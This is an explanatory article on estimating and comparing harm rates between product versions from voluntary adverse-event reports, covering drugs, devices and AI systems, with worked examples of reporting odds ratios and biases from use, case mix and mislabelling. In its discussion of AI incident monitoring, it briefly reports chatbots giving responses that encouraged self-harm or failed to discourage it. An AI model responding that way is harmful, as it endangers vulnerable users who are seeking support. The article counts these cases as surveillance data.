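# Comparing Harm Rates Between Product Versions From Voluntary Reports

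## What voluntary reports record and what a rate requires

A voluntary report is an account of harm that a user, a professional or a bystander chose to submit or publish. Drug safety specialists call it a spontaneous report. Regulators collect such reports on medicines, vaccines and medical devices, and several organisations now keep similar records of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these products come in versions, such as a new model of a pump or a new release of a piece of software. Once two versions have been in use, people want to know which does more harm, and voluntary reports are often the first data available.

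Comparing the harm from two versions of a product requires a harm rate for each, which is the number of harms divided by the amount of use during which they could have occurred. That amount of use is called the exposure denominator and may be measured in people, doses, miles or sessions. Dividing the first version's harm rate by the second's gives the rate ratio. A rate ratio of 2 means the first version had twice as many harms for the same amount of use. Voluntary reports give an incomplete count of harms and usually don't record the total amount of use, so a count of reports does not show which version has the higher harm rate.

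### How a report comes about

When a patient develops a rash after starting a new tablet, a report exists only if somebody notices the rash, connects it with the tablet, knows where to report it and takes the trouble to do so. In the United States, clinicians, patients, relatives and lawyers can report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which, according to the FDA, must then pass the report on. In *Reporting By Health Professionals*, the FDA asks for reports of problems that the sender suspects are associated with a product.

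The threshold for reporting is even lower for vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The CDC's *Advisory Guide to the Interpretation of VAERS Data* encourages doctors to report every adverse event after a vaccination, whether or not they blame the vaccine. Anyone else may report too, and the Association of Health Care Journalists points out that the submissions include car accidents. Accepting such a wide range of reports suits a system meant to catch unexpected effects, but it makes the totals hard to interpret.

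Device reports go to a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which contains both voluntary and compulsory reports. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, patients and clinicians may report, while manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. Manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. But the duty begins only when the company or hospital becomes aware of the event, so even a compulsory report can depend on someone choosing to complain.

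The nearest equivalents for AI are public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the OECD's monitor lists thousands of documented harms, in fields as different as self-driving cars and health chatbots.

In 2026 the FDA began to merge its seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year, into one Adverse Event Monitoring System. It planned to move device reports from the MAUDE database into the new system by the end of May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in August. The merger should make reports easier to find, but the FDA warns on the new system's page that nobody can use them to estimate how often an event occurs.

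### What the record holds

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields of a device report, including the brand, model and lot numbers, date of the event, codes for device and patient problems, the patient's age and sex, the outcome, and a narrative. Fields that the submitter left empty do not appear. Some fields cover the history of the individual device, such as its age or the year it was implanted. No field gives the number of other devices of the same model that were working without trouble on the day of the event.

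*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) describes the same gap for drugs. Spontaneous reports cover only people who took a drug and then had a health event, so the total number of users is unknown and an incidence rate cannot be calculated from the reports alone. The missing number is occasionally available from another source. During the COVID-19 emergency, for example, CDC received reliable counts of the doses given, according to its *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*.

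Even the numerator of a harm rate needs care, because manufacturers may sometimes describe many events in a single "summary report". HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) gives figures from a study of these filings by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues in *The BMJ*. From July 2019 to June 2025, MAUDE received 6,308 summary reports containing 159,503 events, or about 25 events each. In 423 of them, the manufacturer had wrongly entered "1" as the number of events, which removed 11,902 events from the total. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the FDA announced the end of an earlier summary programme in 2019 but kept allowing the practice through exemptions it never made public. If one device's maker files summaries and another's files each event separately, comparing report counts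 gives a wrong result even before accounting for how much each device is used.

The public VAERS files once held only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. Since May 2025 they have also included later reports on the same combination, whether from the same sender or a different one, so anyone who counts rows will count some events twice.

Late reporting also distorts the count. Schneider (2025) writes in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that nearly 30% of the reports sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022 were late or had missing or invalid dates. A backlog of late reports is likely to lower the newest version's count the most, since its reports have had the least time to arrive.

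### The regulator's warning

The FDA's description of its MAUDE database states that the reports are not intended "to compare adverse event occurrence rates across devices", and it rules out using them to follow a rate over time. The second restriction matters as much as the first here, because comparing a version with its successor usually also means comparing an earlier period with a later one.

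The FDA bases its warning on under-reporting, inaccuracies in the reports, the lack of any check that the device caused the event, and the lack of information about how often people use the device. It words the warning a little differently on a second page, where it says that the reports "alone" cannot support a comparison of event rates between devices. That wording leaves some room for analysts to compare rates by adding the missing information from other sources, and every serious method for comparing versions is an attempt to do this.

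People draw claims about cause, incidence or the relative safety of drugs from spontaneous reports often enough that the habit has a name, "pharmacovigilance syndrome", which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. They insist on distinguishing how often people report an event from how likely it is. This distinction applies equally to raw counts and to more refined measures computed from reports, such as the reporting odds ratio, which compares the make-up of two products' reports. The paper defends these measures for their proper use, the early detection of rare and unexpected reactions. A handful of well-described cases can justify an investigation even when the rate is unknown.

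### The reporting identity

The FDA's objections become easier to handle as parts of one equation. For a given version over a given period:

**expected reports = (use × harm rate × reporting probability) + mistaken reports**

Use is the exposure denominator of the harm rate, so multiplying the two gives the expected number of harms the version causes. Multiplying that number by the reporting probability, which is the chance that a harm is reported if it occurs, gives the expected number of true reports. All other reports are mistaken: reports of harms that did not happen or that the product did not cause, duplicate reports of the same event, and reports that list the wrong version. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions, since the actual count will vary by chance.

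Three of the FDA's complaints now have a place. Under-reporting means that the reporting probability is below 1 by some unknown amount. Missing information on frequency of use means that the first factor is unknown. Unverified causes add to the mistaken reports, and for these an analyst would need yet another number from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* notes that judging whether an event is unusually common after vaccination requires its background rate, meaning its normal rate in the general population, and that the public VAERS data do not include it. (Inaccuracies can do damage anywhere in the equation, depending on which field is wrong.)

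Santoro describes a version of the same problem for AI. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. In the equation, the first is a change in the harm rate, the second and third raise the reporting probability, and the fourth is a change in use. Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception because regulators can obtain the miles driven and calculate crashes per million miles.

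Miles driven do settle the amount of use. They do not settle what kind of use it was, and a million miles on quiet roads in daylight is a different exposure from a million miles in city traffic. This difficulty is absent from the FDA's list of reasons, yet it would remain even if every harm were reported and every user counted. A version's harm rate is an average over all the things people do with it:

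**harm rate = (share of low-risk use × rate in low-risk use) + (share of high-risk use × rate in high-risk use)**

A version's case mix is the makeup of its users and uses, broken down by characteristics that affect the risk of harm. Two versions that are equally dangerous in every kind of use can still have different overall harm rates if a larger share of one version's use is of the more dangerous kinds.

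### Two versions that are equally dangerous

An invented example shows how much these factors can distort a comparison. A product that people use in sessions has two versions, A and B. In both versions, low-risk use causes 10 harms per 100,000 sessions and high-risk use causes 100. The versions differ in how much they are used, what share of that use is high-risk, and how readily people report harm. No reports are mistaken.

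| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share of high-risk use | 10% | 40% |
| Harms in low-risk use | 90 | 180 |
| Harms in high-risk use | 100 | 1,200 |
| All harms | 190 | 1,380 |
| Harms per 100,000 sessions | 19 | 46 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% |
| Expected reports | 19 | 276 |

Version A has 900,000 low-risk sessions, which cause 90 harms, and 100,000 high-risk sessions, which cause 100. One in ten of these 190 harms leads to a report, so we expect 19 reports. The same calculation gives 1,380 harms for version B, where one harm in five leads to a report, so we expect 276 reports.

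B therefore has 14.5 times as many reports as A. To see where the ratio comes from, start with A's 19 reports and give A the features of B one at a time. Three times the use, with nothing else changed, brings the reports to 57. Moving to B's case mix raises the harm rate from 19 to 46 per 100,000 sessions, a factor of 2.42, and the reports to 138. Doubling the reporting probability then yields 276. The report ratio is the product of the three steps:

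**14.5 = 3 (use) × 2.42 (case mix) × 2 (reporting)**

The rate ratio between B and A is exactly 1 in both low-risk and high-risk use, so the versions themselves account for none of the overall difference.

Triple use and double reporting inflate B's count without making its average session more harmful. The case mix, which accounts for the factor of 2.42, does make B's average session more harmful, so a hospital or insurer planning for the harm has reason to care about it. But that factor doesn't show that moving the same person, with the same task, from A to B raises the danger.

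All of this is visible because the example was built from the inside. An analyst sees only the 19 and the 276. Behind those two numbers stand six unknown ones, a use, a harm rate and a reporting probability for each version, and a great many combinations fit. Suppose that everything about A is as above. Then each of these descriptions of B leads to 276 expected reports:

| Sessions with B | B's harms per 100,000 sessions | B's reporting probability | Rate ratio, B to A |
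|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 46 | 20% | 2.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 276 | 10% | 14.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 9.2 | 30% | 0.48 |

The first row is the example. In the second, B is used as much as A and people report its harms just as readily, so the ratio of 14.5 is due entirely to B's higher harm rate. In the third, B causes less than half as much harm per session as A, but it has many reports because it is very widely used and its users report harms readily.

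Waiting for more reports would not help the analyst choose between the rows. More reports would give a more precise estimate of the product of the three factors, but would not show how much each factor contributes. Mistaken reports would add to the uncertainty. Ten for each version would make the counts 29 and 286 and lower the ratio from 14.5 to 9.9, with no change in any harm.

If none of the reports is mistaken, at least 19 harms occurred with A and at least 276 with B, since true reports cannot outnumber harms. B's higher minimum is compatible with every row of the table, including the one in which B is the safer version.

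## Defining the versions, the event and the unit of use

The calculations for versions A and B assumed that every report named the right version, that one definition of harm applied to both, and that sessions were a sensible measure of use. With real reports, an analyst has to settle these points before counting anything, and also decide which question the comparison should answer.

### What counts as a version

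Two copies of a product belong to the same version if they are alike in everything that might affect the harm. For a drug, the version may be a formulation, one manufacturer's product or even a single batch. For a device, it may be a hardware generation and its software build. For an AI system, the version should include more than the model. It should also cover the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools such as web search, and safeguards such as a filter that blocks certain answers, because changing any of these can change how the same model behaves. If a developer releases a new model and a stricter filter on the same day, harm reports can at best be used to compare the old and new combinations of model and filter. They can't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

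A narrow definition makes the comparison more exact, but it works only if the reports contain enough detail to apply it. EU rules require member states to make sure reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, identify both the brand and the batch. Klein, Scholl and colleagues (2015), in *Traceability of Biologics in The Netherlands*, examined 1,523 Dutch reports and found an identifiable brand name in 76% of them and a batch number in 5%. They suspect that poor hospital records are the main cause. None of the 34 hospital pharmacists who answered their survey said their hospital's electronic systems routinely recorded batch numbers. Community pharmacists gave the brand name in 96% of their reports, while hospital doctors and nurses gave it in 68%. If one version goes mainly to hospitals and the other to community pharmacies, dropping the reports without a brand name would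 therefore remove a larger share of the hospital version's reports.

A report that names the wrong product is harder to spot than one that names none. Patients may take a generic drug and report the familiar brand name. Bohn, Kortepeter and colleagues (2015) read the narratives of 2,500 reports for *Patterns in spontaneous adverse event reporting among branded and generic antiepileptic drugs*, and in 84% of them could not tell whether the patient had taken the brand or a generic. The company that sent the report is also a poor guide to which version the patient took, since brand manufacturers sent most of the reports even when generics made up over 90% of the prescriptions dispensed.

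Names and codes don't always match products one to one. *Barriers towards effective pharmacovigilance systems of biosimilars in rheumatology* describes four filgrastim products in Mexico that shared a single code number, so researchers could not tell which one a patient had received. One product can also have several names. *RxNorm for drug name normalization* found 12 names for one combination of aspirin and oxycodone in FAERS, the FDA's database of drug reports before the merger. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* reports that a synthetic version of the drug teriparatide has a different brand name under each of its 11 European approval procedures. An analyst who searches for only one of these names will undercount reports for that version.

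One AI product name often covers several models. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives "ChatGPT" as an example. During 2025 the name could mean GPT-4o, GPT-5 as released in August or GPT-5 as updated in October, and OpenAI published different rates of undesirable answers for each. The date of a conversation helps identify the model, but users can pick one other than the default. If a developer changes the system prompt without announcing it, or the product automatically routes each request to one of several models, even the user may be unable to tell which version answered, and only the developer's logs could show it.

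### How wrong labels change a ratio

In the running example, version A has 19 reports and version B has 276. Suppose that one report in five names the wrong version, whichever version it really concerns:

**reports naming A = (0.8 × 19) + (0.2 × 276) = 70.4**

**reports naming B = (0.8 × 276) + (0.2 × 19) = 224.6**

The ratio of reports falls from 14.5 to 3.2. Version A loses about 4 reports to B and gains about 55 from it, because B started with many more. If half of all reports named the wrong version, the ratio would be 1 regardless of its true value.

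The effect on the reporting rate ratio, which divides each version's reports by its use, can be worse. With correct labels, B has 92 reports per million sessions and A has 19, a ratio of 4.84. With one label in five wrong, the ratio is 1.06, and the two versions look almost the same. With one in four wrong, it drops to 0.85, so B seems to have fewer reports per session than A. Random swapping makes the two report counts more equal, but B has three times as many sessions, so equal counts would give it a third of A's rate. If people who were unsure of the version instead guessed in proportion to each version's use, the ratio would move towards 1 without passing it.

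Naming errors that run mostly in one direction can create a difference in reporting rates where none exists. If a brand and a generic have equal use and 100 reports each, but half of the generic's reports name the brand, the counts become 150 and 50, a ratio of 3. Chao and Skup (2015), in *Nomenclature and Traceability Debate for Biosimilars*, found a similar pattern after generics came on the market. In FAERS, the event rate for brand-name levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, peaked at about 10 times the rate for its generics, while in insurance claims the ratio between brand and generic stayed roughly constant. They concluded that many reports named the brand when the patient had taken a generic. Most of the team worked for AbbVie, which makes brand-name biologics and has an interest in the distinct names they recommend. Some of the gap could also have come from generic manufacturers passing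 on fewer reports, which is consistent with Bohn and colleagues' findings.

If an analyst can check a sample of reports against pharmacy records or usage logs, they can estimate the error rate and solve the equations above for the original counts. With an error rate of one in five, 70.4 and 224.6 become 19 and 276 again. But the correction is sensitive to the error rate used, and an analyst who assumed one in four would calculate that version A had minus 7 reports.

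### The event, its duplicates and its date

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate events that caused harm from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. They note that "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database accepts both harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor lists potential dangers separately as "hazards". Counting near misses for one version and injuries for the other would not show which version is more harmful.

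A report's category in a database may not establish what happened. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on AI-enabled medical devices. Two were categorized as "death", both about the same blood glucose monitor, but neither narrative indicated that the device had contributed. A workable definition of the event therefore has to specify what the narrative must contain. Whoever applies it should preferably not know which version each report concerns.

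Several people may report the same event, and journalists may cover it for months. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases linking chatbots to self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described no particular case, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. The apparent rise was then threefold instead of tenfold, and the numbers were too small to support any trend. The monitor groups articles on the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a case that stays in the news can produce several entries.

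Drug databases allow more mechanical checks for duplicates. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, treated two FAERS reports as duplicates if they had the same case number or agreed on nine fields, including the product, the reactions, the patient's age and sex, the event date and the reporter type. This rule will catch a report that someone sent twice, but it will miss separate reports of the same reaction from a patient and a doctor, because the reporter type differs. It can also miss duplicates that spell the product's name differently.

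Merging duplicate reports is better than deleting all but one, since one report may give the version number that another leaves out. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

Analysts often infer the version from the date, assuming that harm after a release came from the new version. This requires the date of the harm, but many reports give only the date the database received them. Babic and colleagues found no event date in 32% of the reports on AI-enabled devices, compared with 21.9% for devices in general. Half of the FAERS reports on diabetes drugs that Dedefo and colleagues studied had no event date. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* cautions that device reports grouped by year of receipt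 partly reflect delays in reporting.

Using the date of receipt adds the old version's late reports to the new version's count. Using the date of harm avoids this, but the new version's count will be missing reports that have yet to arrive. An analyst can reduce this second problem by counting, for both versions, only reports that arrived within a fixed time after the harm, such as 90 days. Leaving out reports with no event date would make the share of serious harms too large, since Dedefo and colleagues found an event date in 61% of serious FAERS reports and 42% of the others.

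### The unit of use

So far the running example has measured use in sessions. Suppose, for this comparison only, that 100,000 people used version A and 250,000 used version B. A session lasts 6 minutes with A and 20 minutes with B, and a task that takes three sessions with A takes one with B. The harm counts are still 190 for A and 1,380 for B.

| Harms per 100,000 | Version A | Version B | Rate ratio, B to A |
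|---|---|---|---|
| People | 190 | 552 | 2.9 |
| Sessions | 19 | 46 | 2.42 |
| Tasks | 57 | 46 | 0.81 |
| Hours | 190 | 138 | 0.73 |

Version B has the higher harm rate per person and per session, but version A has the higher rate per task and per hour. All four calculations are correct. The most useful unit for a decision is usually the one that would stay the same whichever version people used. An office with a fixed number of documents should count tasks, because it would need three sessions with A to do the work of one with B. A hospital choosing a pump for its patients should count patients.

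The unit also has to suit how the harm occurs. According to Mengesha and colleagues, people who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots had often exchanged thousands of messages with them. Counting users or conversations gives such heavy use the same weight as a single question.

The choice of unit can change the result of a comparison, as reports on one medical implant show. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* collected 1,016 reported events with a magnetic rod that surgeons implant in children's spines. Roughly 6,000 children are estimated to have the implant, which gives about one reported event for every six children. Most of them have two rods, so the rate per rod is about one event for every twelve. A newer design that needed only one rod and had the same event rate per child would look about twice as dangerous per rod.

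### Three questions, three answers

With the unit fixed as sessions again, "Is version B more harmful than version A?" can still mean at least three things.

| Question | Calculation | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Is B more harmful in the same kind of use? | 10 ÷ 10 and 100 ÷ 100 | 1 |
| Is B more harmful per session, as people actually use it? | 46 ÷ 19 | 2.42 |
| Does B cause more harm in total? | 1,380 ÷ 190 | 7.3 |

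The first answer is for a person choosing a version for a particular job. An insurer that covers each session needs the second, and a health service that must treat the injured needs the third. The answers can point in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot responses to people seeking help over self-harm rose about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while such conversations tripled, so total harm rose but harm per conversation fell. They add that a full analysis should subtract any harm that the product prevented by replacing something else. For example, B's extra two million sessions may have replaced something more dangerous.

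Whether to remove the gap between 1 and 2.42 depends on why B had the larger share of high-risk use. If doctors gave a new pump to their sickest patients, those patients would have been at high risk with the old pump too. Their illness is a confounder because it affected both the choice of pump and the chance of harm, so an analyst who wants the effect of the pump should adjust for it. But if B is an AI agent that can work unsupervised, and people therefore give it risky jobs they would never have given A, the riskier use is a consequence of releasing B. Someone deciding whether the release was a good idea should leave the effect of that use in the comparison.

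Both may be true at once. Suppose that high-risk use would have grown from 10% to 25% of sessions even if B had never appeared. Version A would then have caused 32.5 harms per 100,000 sessions, against the 46 that B caused, so the release raised the rate by a factor of 1.42. The remaining factor of 1.71, from 19 to 32.5, would have occurred without the release. Nobody can observe the 25% directly. Following the same users through the change gives some indication, because a sudden turn to riskier tasks just after they moved to B would suggest that B prompted it. The methods for removing the confounding part, described later, depend on making this decision first.

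### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes most of these choices explicit: "Among *subject* that *opportunity*, how many *risk event* per *timeframe*?" The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, and the risk event is the harm to count. In their chatbot study, the subject was conversations between US users and AI systems, and the opportunity was a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a response that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and the timeframe was a calendar year.

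They based the form on one from medicine called PICO, which stands for patient, intervention, comparison and outcome. Theirs has no separate place for a comparison, because they designed it to follow one kind of harm from one period to the next. To compare versions, an analyst can put the version into the opportunity and ask the question twice. For the running example it might read:

**Among adults' sessions with the product that run on version A and involve a high-risk task, how many lead to an injury needing medical treatment per calendar quarter, by date of injury?**

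The second question is the same, with B in place of A. Dividing the answer to each question by the number of sessions that fit its description gives the two rates for the same kind of use. If both questions leave out the words "and involve a high-risk task", the same steps give the rates for the versions as people actually use them. Comparing the two counts without dividing by sessions answers the question about total harm.

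A precise question can leave very few reports to count. A question about completed suicides among teenagers would exclude adults and attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues suggest revising a question when far more reports match part of it than match all of it. In a version comparison, the analyst can widen the age group or include less severe injuries, as long as the change applies to both versions. But accepting reports that don't identify the version would bring back the labelling errors that reduced a ratio from 14.5 to 3.2.

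## Comparing versions by their shares of reports

Often only a product's maker knows how many sessions each version had. Disproportionality analysis does not need that number, because it compares the share of each version's reports that concern the harm. Suppose version B has six times as many reports as version A about a problem that the change of version could not have affected. B's wider use and its users' greater readiness to report would explain the difference. Together, these should also have raised B's harm reports sixfold, so any excess beyond that needs another explanation.

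Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, date the idea to the 1970s and its use in routine screening to the late 1990s. Drug safety organisations wanted to find unexpected side effects in very large databases, so they usually compared one drug with all the others. Comparing two versions uses the same arithmetic, but the size of the ratio also matters, whereas in screening it is enough that the ratio stands out.

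### The two-by-two table

Suppose the sign-in screen in the running example also sometimes freezes. A and B use the same sign-in software, so it freezes 50 times in every 100,000 sessions with either version, whether the use is low-risk or high-risk. People report a freeze as readily as they report harm. An analyst can therefore use freezes as a reference event, meaning a reported event that the change of version is assumed not to affect and that stands in for the amount of use.

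Version A has 500 freezes in 1,000,000 sessions, and users report one in ten of them, for a total of 50 reports. Version B has 1,500 freezes in 3,000,000 sessions, and users report one in five, for a total of 300.

| | Reports of harm | Reports of the reference event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | a = 276 | b = 300 | 576 |
| Version A | c = 19 | d = 50 | 69 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of B's reports by its share of A's:

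**PRR = (a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d)) = (276 ÷ 576) ÷ (19 ÷ 69) = 1.74**

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. B has 0.92 harm reports for every reference report, and A has 0.38:

**ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (276 ÷ 300) ÷ (19 ÷ 50) = 2.42**

Since counts vary by chance, analysts give the ROR with a 95% confidence interval. The usual method, which *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* sets out for a pair of cancer drugs, works with the natural logarithm of the ratio:

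**standard error of ln(ROR) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(1/276 + 1/300 + 1/19 + 1/50) = 0.282**

**95% interval = exp(ln(2.42) ± 1.96 × 0.282) = 1.39 to 4.21**

The smallest count widens the interval most. Here A's 19 harm reports contribute about two-thirds of the sum under the square root. Even if B had ten times as many reports of both kinds, the interval would run from 1.42 to 4.12. When a new release is compared with an older version, whichever version is used less limits the precision of the comparison.

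When screening for side effects, drug safety specialists use cut-offs to decide which results to investigate further. Cutroneo and colleagues list the common ones. The ROR rule requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. One rule for the PRR requires at least three reports, a PRR of 2 or more, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from what chance would produce) of 4 or more. The 645 reports in the running example meet the ROR rule but not this PRR rule.

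### Ratios that rest on few reports

Screening a whole database produces many ratios based on very few reports. Suling and Pigeot point out that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions would give 225 million tables like the one above. Suppose one table has a single report where we would expect 0.1 based on the rest of the database. The ratio of observed to expected reports is 10, the same as for 100 reports where we would expect 10, but the single report is much weaker evidence. Bayesian methods therefore start by assuming that most ratios are close to 1, and move each estimate away from 1 only as far as the number of reports justifies. A simple method is to add half a report to both the observed and the expected count. The single report then gives 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5, while the hundred reports give 100.5 ÷ 10.5 = 9.6. Two widely used measures that shrink ratios toward 1 are the information component,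 which puts the ratio on a logarithmic scale, and the empirical Bayes geometric mean.

*Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* uses both to check RORs that might rest on small counts. But shrinkage protects only against chance. Fusaroli and colleagues warn that neither shrinkage nor a confidence interval corrects systematic bias, and that both can hide weak but real effects.

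These two measures also suit a large database better than a comparison of two versions. Van Holle and Bauchau (2014) note in *The upper bound to the Relative Reporting Ratio* that both measures assume each product makes up a negligible fraction of the reports. In the running example, B accounts for 576 of the 645 reports. If harm reports made up the same share of each version's reports, we would expect 263 of the 295 harm reports to concern B. The actual number is 276, so the ratio of observed to expected is only 1.05. Even if all 295 concerned B, the ratio would be only 1.12. An analyst who wants shrinkage in a two-version comparison should apply it to the ROR instead. In this example, adding half a report to each of the four cells lowers the ROR only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.38, because none of the counts is very small.

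### When the ROR equals the rate ratio

The ROR of 2.42 is exactly the ratio of the two versions' harm rates per session, 46 and 19 per 100,000, even though no session counts went into it. The reporting identity explains why. If there are no mistaken reports, each version's counts are:

**harm reports = use × harm rate × reporting probability for harm**

**reference reports = use × reference rate × reporting probability for the reference event**

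Dividing the harm reports by the reference reports removes use, which appears in both lines. Doing this for each version and then dividing B's result by A's gives:

**ROR = rate ratio × (A's reference rate ÷ B's reference rate) × (B's relative reporting ÷ A's relative reporting)**

Relative reporting here means the reporting probability for harm divided by the reporting probability for the reference event. The ROR equals the rate ratio when both brackets equal 1. That happens if the reference event is equally common with both versions, and if people's readiness to report harm, compared with their readiness to report the reference event, is the same for both. (Two errors of the same size in opposite directions would also cancel, but nobody could count on that.)

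The comparison doesn't require users of the two versions to report at the same rate. B's users report harm twice as readily as A's do, but they also report freezes twice as readily, so the difference cancels out of the ROR. The comparison also doesn't require people to report harm and freezes at the same rate. If people reported only one freeze in a hundred with A and two in a hundred with B, the reference counts would shrink to 5 and 30 and the ROR would still be 2.42, but the interval would be much wider, from 0.84 to 6.95.

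The ROR removes two of the three factors behind the report ratio of 14.5, use and reporting. It doesn't remove the third, case mix, because B's larger share of high-risk sessions raises its harm reports but not its reports of frozen screens. A and B are equally dangerous in each kind of use, but the table doesn't show this. If the reports describe the kind of use, an analyst can compute a separate ROR for each kind.

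Now suppose that B came with improved sign-in software that halved the freezes. B would have 150 reference reports instead of 300:

**ROR = (276 ÷ 150) ÷ (19 ÷ 50) = 4.84**

The ratio has doubled with no change in any harm. The same 150 reports would appear if B's users reported only half of the freezes they would once have reported. Then the condition on relative reporting fails, and the ROR is again 4.84. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations from a real doubling of the harm rate.

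*On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) works out the reporting condition for drugs. It divides under-reporting into a part common to all reports, a part specific to the drug, a part specific to the reaction, and a part specific to the combination of drug and reaction. Only the last part affects the ROR. In the paper's example, patients on chemotherapy expect hair loss, so they and their doctors rarely report it. Hair loss is relatively rare with terbinafine, a drug often used for fungal nail infections, but patients report it fairly often because they were treating a mostly cosmetic problem. An ROR comparing terbinafine with chemotherapy would therefore exaggerate terbinafine's part in hair loss. A comparison of product versions can be distorted in the same way if, for instance, news coverage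 prompts users of the new version to report one particular harm and nothing else.

Their proof relates the reported reactions to all the reactions that occurred. Inferring harm per unit of use requires the other condition, that the product does not affect the reference events. The proof also does not deal with differences between patients. In Dutch reports from the 1990s on people over 50, the same team found an ROR of 1.58 (95% interval 1.21 to 2.05) between diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body, and signs of heart failure. Doctors often prescribe diuretics to treat heart failure, so the illness may have led to the drug use rather than resulted from it.

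Mistaken reports do not cancel out of the ROR either. In the running example, ten mistaken harm reports for each version would lower it from 2.42 to 1.64. Wrong version labels distort the ROR less than they distort the reporting rate ratio, provided they affect harm reports and reference reports equally. The ROR falls to 1.28 if one label in five is wrong and to 1.20 if one in four is. Unlike the reporting rate ratio, it cannot cross 1 as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

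### The dispute over the two ratios

A drug safety journal published an exchange on whether reports can yield a rate ratio at all. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argued that the PRR does not estimate relative risk but the ROR can, if the analyst treats the reports as data for a case-control study. Such a study compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls), and uses the controls to estimate how common an exposure was in the population the cases came from. In the running example, the harm reports are the cases and the freeze reports are the controls. B's share of the freeze reports stands in for its share of use, weighted by how readily its users report.

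They compared the PRR with an older measure from death registries, the proportional mortality ratio, which has the same weakness. If an occupation has unusually few deaths from heart disease, cancer will make up a larger share of its deaths even if its cancer death rate is normal. Recasting that measure as an odds ratio and carefully choosing which other deaths to include had already improved it. They wanted analysts to choose reference reports with the same care, and said this would also expose how weak the data can be.

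In the same issue, Waller, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio versus the proportional reporting ratio*, called the contest "deuce", the tennis term for a level score. That is fair for screening. The two ratios nearly agree when the event makes up a small share of all reports. With ten times as many reference reports for both versions, the PRR in the running example would be 2.30, close to the ROR of 2.42. In the actual table, harm accounts for almost half of B's reports, and the PRR is only 1.74. Because the PRR also counts harm reports in its denominators, it understates a large excess of harm. The ROR is therefore the better measure of the size of a difference between two versions, but this advantage still depends on the two conditions, and using the ROR does not ensure that they hold.

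### Choosing the comparator and the reference events

The analyst has two choices to make: which product to compare with, and which other reports to count.

The usual comparator in drug safety is every other drug in the database. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend it for a first screening, with narrower comparisons as later checks, because a narrow comparator can hide a real problem. For example, a cancer drug that damages the heart may stand out against all other drugs but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. Comparing two versions of one product can likewise hide a problem they share. An ROR of 1 between A and B would mean only that they appear equally harmful, and both could be dangerous.

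Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare two drugs directly. They write that the analyst should ideally first show that both drugs have equal overall reporting rates and no differential reporting. The ROR does not require equal overall reporting, because any difference that affects all of a version's reports alike cancels out in the derivation. Their concern about differential reporting still applies, as does their warning that the two drugs' patients may differ. Successive versions of a product often have more similar users than two different drugs do, which makes the comparison more defensible, but a new version also tends to attract attention and early adopters.

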